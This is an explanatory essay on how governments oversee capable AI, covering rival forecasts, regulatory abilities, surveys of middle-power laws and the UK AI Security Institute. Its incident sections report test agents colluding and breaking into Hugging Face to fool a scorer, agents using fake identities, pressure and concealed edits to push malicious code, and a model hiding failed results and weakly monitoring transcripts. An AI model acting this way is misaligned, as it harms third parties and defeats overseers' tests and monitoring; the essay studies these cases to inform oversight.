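# Public institutions for overseeing capable AI and sharing its benefits

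## What does it mean for people and capable machines to coexist?

Public policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has two broad aims, which are to keep AI systems from causing serious harm and to see that most people gain from them. Governments pursued the same aims with electricity, cars and medicines. They typically set up regulators to prevent harm and left much of the sharing of benefits to the job market, supplemented by taxes and public services. AI is harder because one system can write software, draft a contract and answer a medical question, so no single regulator's remit covers it. The few companies that build the most capable systems also know far more about them than any government does.

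Policy writers sometimes call the outcome they hope for "coexistence". In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe it as a condition in which humans keep meaningful agency. They argue that building it also requires enough stability among rival powers. "Meaningful agency" is vague, but a workable reading is that people can still decide what AI systems do, can stop them, and have a livelihood that does not depend on the goodwill of the systems' owners.

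### The systems and the terms

General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The model behind the chatbot ChatGPT is an example because it can translate a letter, repair a program and explain a blood test, while a program that only reads X-rays is not general-purpose. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Models lose this status quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but stopped being one long ago.

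Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But training compute is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a worse one when developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

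An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software and other tools. A chatbot told about a slow website will list likely causes, while an agent can open the site's code, run tests, change the faulty part and check that the change worked.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, runs one of the best known. It collects tasks, mostly in software, measures how long each takes a skilled person, and reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon was about 30 seconds for the first ChatGPT model, four minutes for GPT-4, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase from GPT-4 in just under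 three years.

Measurements at the top of the scale are rough. When METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks, only 31 were eight hours or longer. It had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound on the result was still 2.3 times the central figure.

By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models that the public can use, with a few American and Chinese rivals some months behind. The companies also hold stronger models that they have not released, which Mowshowitz (2026) treats as essential to judging the pace of progress in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) Public products therefore give an out-of-date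 picture of the technology.

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. It depends on staff, money, information and authority, and passing a law supplies at most the authority. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the costs of not modernising it are enormous and well known. A ministry similarly lacks capacity if it can order a company to hand over test results but employs nobody who can interpret them.

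### Two public tasks

Preventing serious harm means guarding against accidents, deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, and systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Ensuring that most people gain involves incomes, prices, public services and access to the technology. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, since AI could be safe and still leave most people poorer, or enrich nearly everyone before causing serious harm.

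The two tasks nevertheless need the same resources, and the first is information. A safety official wants to know how fast models are improving to judge how long there is to prepare. A finance minister can use the same figure to estimate how soon income might shift from wages to profits. Both depend on a few firms for this information, and at present those firms largely set the terms for sharing it.

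In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could accelerate other developers. That is a respectable reason, perhaps even a safety reason, but the redactions leave everyone outside the two organisations unable to check the finding.

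METR could not insist on access to the data or on its publication. A government with the right legal powers could demand the data and keep the trade secrets confidential. Authority matters just as much for sharing the benefits, because the public gets a share of AI profits through taxation only if the state can see those profits and has the power to tax them.

The tasks are only partly linked. Whether people gain from AI will depend much on what happens in hospitals, offices and schools, which a government that watched only the frontier developers would miss. The tasks can also conflict. Holding back a model that turns out to be harmless delays any good it would have done, including its use in defending computer networks. The two main schools of thought about AI and government are divided largely over how much weight to put on the few firms and how much on the many places where people use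 their products.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations staying in control of it throughout.

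*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument on the delay between an invention and its effects. First, researchers create a capability. Companies then turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk of the same title illustrate the sequence with language models, which were turned into AI code editors that individuals then began using to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a model that designs better drugs does not shorten the time a clinical trial needs to show whether a drug works.

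The evidence is mostly about how much people use AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which is the basis for the claim that it spread at record speed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious early users, and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

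These figures are good evidence that access is different from use. They are weaker evidence about the future, partly because they predate agents that can do a day's work. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically. They rightly take this as proof that product design matters, but it also means that one company removed a barrier to adoption with a single release.

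*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* locates the important limits outside AI systems, in regulation, liability, institutions and human habits, so a system cannot escape them by improving its own design. On this view, faster progress in the laboratory does not change the forecast, which makes the thesis hard to refute with news about capabilities. Its proponents concede in a footnote that it might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

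### Systems that may soon improve themselves

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Its team expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research, leading to what they call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence). Such systems would learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do so faster and more cheaply. In late 2025, members of both camps wrote an essay together for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, three of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, two to four years later than their estimates that April.

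This camp replies to the argument from slow adoption by saying that past technologies could not help with their own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which presents both positions, gives the camp's main claim, that very capable systems might adapt themselves to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. If so, little about what comes next can be inferred from the history of electricity. The argument is coherent, but it concerns systems that do not currently exist, and it includes no account of how a capable system would get round a legal requirement for human approval.

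The evidence about research inside the AI companies is more concrete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, but a METR investigation, summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), looked at progress itself. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

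Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that the findings appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson, inferring from the redactions that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. Neither inference is safe, since METR itself wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations.

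Even with a wide margin of error, the finding casts doubt on something both camps believed a year earlier. They argued in a joint essay that, before strong AGI, automating part of AI research would speed up the whole process only modestly, because some other step would become the bottleneck. A doubling is arguably more than modest. The finding does not show that the acceleration will continue, or that it will affect the wider economy soon.

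### What each view asks of government

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harms that nobody predicted. Most of this work would fall to existing bodies, because they think AI's risks and benefits both appear when people deploy it. Medical regulators would deal with AI in medicine, and courts would apply malpractice law to doctors who relied on it carelessly. They expect workers to move to other tasks as machines take over old ones, as they have before, and supervising AI to become a growing part of many jobs. Their view is compatible with many new laws. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes or the displacement of workers.

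The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, finds that current efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Those who expect rapid change want governments to see inside AI companies while models are still in development, and to have institutions ready to act before the need is obvious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues for early work because some challenges arise early and some opportunities to meet them close early, so people cannot leave everything to wiser AI systems later. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Anthropic has said that AI companies, itself included, should prepare for a coordinated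 slowdown if models begin to build their successors. Rapid change could also threaten people's incomes. Displaced workers have usually found other work by switching to new tasks, but strong AGI would by definition be better than people at switching. Governments would then need another way to get income to people, and might have little time to build it.

A government can accept part of either package. Narayanan and Kapoor note that their economic argument, about slow adoption, is largely separate from their safety argument. The safety argument is that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. A government could accept the economic argument and still doubt the safety one. There is some reason for doubt, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against harm that begins inside a developer's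 own tests, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The two camps disagree less about the next few years than their titles suggest. In the Asterisk essay, both support mandatory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits, whistleblower protections, and technical expertise inside government to track what AI can do. Both also think that a rapid jump in capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

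The remaining dispute is mainly over whether to create drastic powers in advance, such as the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For instance, a licence that only the largest developers could obtain would shield them from competition and could widen the inequality that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be among AI's ordinary harms. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, argues that it is a mistake to put off preparing for a risk because it is not yet immediate. The case for standing powers to halt development depends on who is right about 2030, but the case for starting to hire staff who understand frontier models does not, because they would be useful in either future and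 take years to recruit and train.

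## Which abilities does a government need to oversee general-purpose AI?

A government needs six abilities to oversee general-purpose AI: obtaining information about models and incidents, testing models, setting rules, compelling companies to act, responding to emergencies, and revising the rules as evidence changes. It needs staff who understand frontier models, and those staff need material to examine and someone who can act on their findings. A government can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might run an excellent laboratory that has no power to issue orders.

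### What each ability requires

Where companies set the terms for sharing information, the usual remedy is a legal duty to report. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, divide such a duty into four parts: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. If any part is missing, the duty is unenforceable in practice. European data protection law has all four, since a company must tell a named authority about a breach of personal data within 72 hours or face a fine. Lawmakers also have to decide what to do about near misses, in which a system does something dangerous but hurts nobody. Near misses usually outnumber disasters, and they alert regulators to dangers without anyone being hurt.

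Testing takes skilled staff, computing power and deep access to the models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says investigators of a serious incident would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview employees and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could last weeks or months.

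To set rules for AI, a government has to define which models they cover. South Korea's threshold for training compute is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and its rule covers only models that are also state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's extra duties but not South Korea's. A rule that requires testing also has to state which results count as a failure, or the test will not lead to a decision.

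Officials with the power to compel can demand documents, order a company to fix a safeguard or withdraw a model, and punish a refusal. This power comes mostly from the law. But an order has to specify what should change, and officials who have seen no test results will struggle to write one.

In an emergency, the government needs to be able to use the same powers within hours. It needs a contact at the company who will answer at night and an official with authority to decide before the facts are complete. It also needs to have rehearsed its response, because organisations that first deal with each other in a crisis will waste time working out who does what.

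Revising rules is difficult because acting early may lock in a poor rule, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes regular reviews, such as every three or six months, together with "if-then" triggers that automatically impose stricter controls if a model gains a specified ability or a certain pattern of incidents appears. Xavier has not tried this framework on a real agency. Triggers based on abilities would also work only if someone was testing models for those abilities.

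### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a large number of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It intended them to work separately, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Some of the tasks were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and agents given those tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

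The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. OpenAI had not noticed it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how the attack came to light. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The company found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and announced this on 21 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI, so the first public body to hear about the attack was probably a law enforcement agency, informed by the victim.

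A duty to report would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not yet know what was happening. Governments that want early information therefore need rules about how closely developers monitor their own systems, as well as what they disclose. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The delay also affected OpenAI itself, as agents kept compromising its infrastructure after Hugging Face had shut them out.

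The most detailed outside investigation was voluntary. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but METR found that they already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. This difference matters to a regulator because agents that try to deceive their graders undermine the evaluations on which oversight depends.

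However, OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information, although METR says the report notes every important redaction. The agreed questions left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for preventing another. Those are the things a government would most want to change. METR also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

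METR accepted no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, mostly because the transcripts were too long for people to read unaided. It also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. Still, an investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

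Public authorities took longer to act. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, 71 days after the company admitted responsibility. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers.

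On 16 November California sued OpenAI, and the complaint contains the best available indication of what legal authority adds to voluntary disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The case is contested, and the two figures may rest on different definitions of an incident, but definitions alone would not easily explain a threefold gap.

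California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI responds that the state appears to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In support of OpenAI's point, METR documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents from several developers acted against their users' intentions, and the UK AI Security Institute has recorded unsanctioned actions by agents in its own tests. But if the problem was widely known, it is harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

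California has a law specifically for frontier developers, SB 53, which requires them to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover this incident and that its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Bonta is instead relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The penalty under the first is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. With two defendants, 80 violations by each would cost $400,000, about the value of the credits METR used in six days. A court might count far more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged conduct. The important request for safety, though, is for an order that OpenAI change its practices.

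Any such order will arrive long after the emergency. OpenAI has meanwhile announced better isolation for its tests, tighter restrictions on internet access and more monitoring. Those may be the right measures, but the company chose them itself. It has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Revising the rules when an embarrassed company asks is better than never revising them, but a fixed review date would let the state reconsider them without waiting for a break-in.

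California could eventually use two of the six abilities with some force: obtaining information and seeking to compel a change. METR did the testing, the two companies handled the emergency, and the rule written for frontier developers had a gap that mattered in this case.

### Governments without a frontier developer

California could reach OpenAI through its courts, but most governments have no frontier developer on their territory. Schwab and colleagues studied what such governments, which they call "AI middle powers", have done. They chose twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil, India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, and counted France and Germany separately from the EU. The study excludes the United States and China.

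Five researchers read the original texts of laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They included 101 documents that either defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or addressed a risk specific to it. From these they extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. AI models helped with much of the extraction, and a researcher checked each entry against the source. If a completed search found nothing on a subject, the team recorded that as a finding. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

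The search found 382 provisions, and 85 of them (22%) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the 85, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. The United Kingdom has twelve, all in two acts about online safety and crime, but none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

The gaps resemble those that the break-in exposed. Only 27 provisions require or recommend reporting serious incidents, and just three of these have both a deadline and a consequence. Outside the EU, no provider in the sample has a binding duty to report. Schwab and colleagues use the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of rights. The intrusion into five customer datasets that Hugging Face reported probably would not qualify, and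 presumably neither would most of the 80 losses of control alleged in California. No jurisdiction in the sample imposes a binding duty to report near misses, and none has assigned a body to compare reports from different developers, so the same failure in several companies' models could be mistaken for unrelated accidents.

Testing gets far more attention, with 136 provisions. Six are binding, and only two apply to model developers, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law. Self-assessment is at least an option in 90 of the 136. Most provisions name a type of test but give no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure.

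The power to compel is even rarer. The documents name 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, and the study classes nine as dedicated AI regulators. That count is generous, because five of the nine have no enforcement powers. Those five are the UK AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Canada, Germany, India and Australia, which most people would call testing institutes. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but of these bodies only the EU AI Office can act on its findings.

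About four in five of the 144 bodies existed before they began working on AI, which is roughly the arrangement Narayanan and Kapoor favour. A financial regulator, for example, already has powers over banks and a working channel for incident reports, so banks tend to take its guidance seriously. The drawback is that existing reporting duties cover only the kinds of incident they were written for. Even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment.

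The team built its categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. A count of provisions also depends on how drafters divided up a text, and is a poor measure of how strong the duties are. Guidance can put more pressure on companies than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the Emirates would risk its licence by ignoring central bank guidance. But this pressure works on firms that the state supervises or buys from, which may not include a developer abroad. These objections weaken the exact figure of 22% more than the finding that few of these governments can make a developer do anything.

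Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an assessment they led for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Contributors came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as well as from European universities and research groups. The assessment used public information up to 31 August 2026 to judge how prepared 24 countries were, with 22 indicators in six dimensions. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical safety and evaluation, on verification and compliance, and on accountability. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

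These six dimensions only partly overlap with the six abilities. The main difference is that the assessment gives credit for having institutions, even though a government can create one without giving it the means to act. But the assessment also covers emergency response, which the twenty-jurisdiction study left out, and it found particularly clear gaps there and in joint exercises across borders. Both surveys found that governments have had an easier time setting up bodies than equipping them. Neither survey could measure state capacity directly, because published documents show a body's formal powers better than the skill of its staff.

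### Should such states govern models at all?

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people and organisations use AI inside their borders, where they have real power, rather than on regulating developers from outside. Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasons. The AI Act was the leading attempt at such regulation, and in his view it has faltered: it has been delayed repeatedly, and every enforcement action against a frontier company carries a political risk. He argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. Europe could once set technology rules for the world partly because few people were paying attention, but now more people are. Meanwhile, countries without a frontier developer absorb the disruption from AI and capture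 few of the gains.

Schwab and colleagues reply that these governments have largely done so already. Most of what the governments have enacted concerns public purchasing, online platforms, banks and the use of AI in government, and it includes 90 prohibitions on uses and 24 on capabilities. Schwab and colleagues treat this as a different design, not a failed attempt to regulate models. Their description seems right, but by giving it they concede much of Leicht's argument.

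The reply's stronger point is that rules on use cannot fully replace rules on development. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety tuning, and every product built on the model inherits the result. A government can prosecute people who make or share the images, but regulating users cannot remove the model's ability to generate them. Schwab and colleagues add that governments could close part of the gap without waiting for a treaty. They already have bodies that evaluate models, and a domestic law could attach consequences to their findings.

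A government with this authority may still lack leverage over developers. If Canada let its institute bar a model that failed a test, the developer could decline to make changes for a market of that size, and Canadians would have to do without the model. The threat of a ban would be more credible if several large economies set the same conditions for entering their markets, which Schwab and colleagues also suggest.

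The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of each side's argument. An unreleased model led the attack during an internal test, so rules about deployment would not have applied. But a government outside the United States could have done little to make OpenAI run its tests differently. Leicht is probably right about where most of these countries can achieve something soon, but following his advice would leave them dependent on American and Chinese authorities for protection against accidents during development. The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have tried to reduce that dependence without a confrontation, by building their own expertise and testing models that companies agree to submit.

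## What can a public testing institute do without legal powers?

A testing institute without legal powers can find out what AI models can do and tell ministers, companies and the public. It cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Britain and the United States both have such institutes. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has published unflattering results about companies whose cooperation it needs. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has about an eighth of the UK institute's funding and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing reports.

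### How the British institute works

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a separate body with its own act of Parliament, so ministers could set it up quickly and could presumably shrink it just as quickly. The institute describes its structure as unique within government and compares its way of working to a startup's. Its technical staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

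The major developers give the institute access to their models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. It has typically tested new models before their public release, with better access than a paying customer gets. Developers usually fit their models with classifiers, filters that block dangerous uses such as cyberattacks, but the institute can switch these off. A government wants to know how much damage a model could do if criminals found a way past the filters, or stole the model and removed them. The results are therefore much better evidence of what a model can do than of what an ordinary user could get from it.

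The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one such evaluation, from July 2026. Staff set AI agents a challenge on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network. In a typical challenge, the agent works by itself over many steps to find a protected piece of data. The institute wanted to compare a new range with an existing one, so it tested seven models across the two ranges, in 122 runs. Repeating a test is important because an agent can take a different route each time. The agents worked inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, to keep them away from the institute's other systems. They also had access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it.

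The institute can measure how fast AI is improving by repeating such tests on newer models. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it first found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to five raises annual growth from almost threefold to more than fivefold.

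The institute also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is roughly how long a government has to prepare after seeing a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model, before the same ability appears in a model that no company can switch off. The institute needs companies' permission only to test the closed models, since it can download the open-weight ones itself.

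### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day, the institute disabled all its users' access to the models under test and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

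The institute then reviewed all 122 runs, using software to scan the transcripts and specialists to analyse them. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across ten runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

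The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. But it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. A developer that tests only its own models could not make this comparison, which is a good argument for a public body that tests every developer's models. The figures are still a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and an agent that picks up its predecessor's accounts is hardly an independent case. The institute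 also says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

The institute was partly to blame. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the classifiers and not instructed the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits, although agents in other runs misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody was watching the tests as they ran. The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

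That admission is more serious because the unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Four days should have been enough to ask whether tests with open internet access needed closer supervision. A public tester with privileged access to dangerous models can cause the kind of accident it exists to prevent, so it needs monitoring rules as much as a developer does.

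The institute handled the aftermath better than OpenAI did. Its own monitoring detected the activity within about three days, while OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents. The institute's findings were public by 5 August, when *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered them. The institute named the models, listed its own mistakes and promised real-time monitoring and tighter control of internet access. It also plans an independent review by METR.

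The institute has said it will change its own tests, but it has no power to make Anthropic explain why Mythos 5 behaved so differently from the other models, or correct the behaviour. It is investigating the incident with both companies, which is probably the quickest way to get an answer as long as they cooperate. If either company stopped cooperating, the institute could do little more than say so publicly.

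### The letter of November 2026

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave a broader warning in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their main conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain".

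They were worried about two trends that reinforce each other. Companies are handing more AI development to AI systems, and those systems are becoming harder to monitor. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the letter's figures for the first trend. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Both figures come from the companies, and each chose its own measure.

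The evidence on monitoring includes the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When Astra itself reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). In 85% of runs, it suspected that someone was examining it.

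The 51% is disturbing because investigators rely on AI models to help them read agents' transcripts. Surprisingly, the reviewer did worse when it could see the reasoning behind an action, perhaps because the reasoning made bad actions sound justified. The 85% is a problem for testing institutes in particular, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes a good result weaker evidence. Suspicion alone does not show that Astra changed its behaviour, though, and percentages like these depend heavily on which tasks and transcripts the testers chose.

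The letter leaves room for disagreement about how worried to be. A lack of evidence that safety methods will work on stronger models does not show that they will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would add that safety does not have to come from inside the model. The July incident gives them some support, since an ordinary code review stopped the worst attempt. But by the institute's account the margin was narrow, so it is hard to be confident that the same defence will hold against stronger agents.

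Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", and he had the institute publish the letter that afternoon. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plans, which include a Cabinet committee on AI, an international agreement called the Manchester Compact and an offer of the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute will also publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

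None of these measures would let the institute demand a model or stop a release. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT providers, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It would bring in reports from many likely victims of an AI-assisted attack, but it would not require the developer to report that its agents had got out of control.

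The Budget provided a further £500 million, to be spent on testing frontier AI, on cyber defences that use AI, and on protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This is not the institute's budget, and the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to testing.

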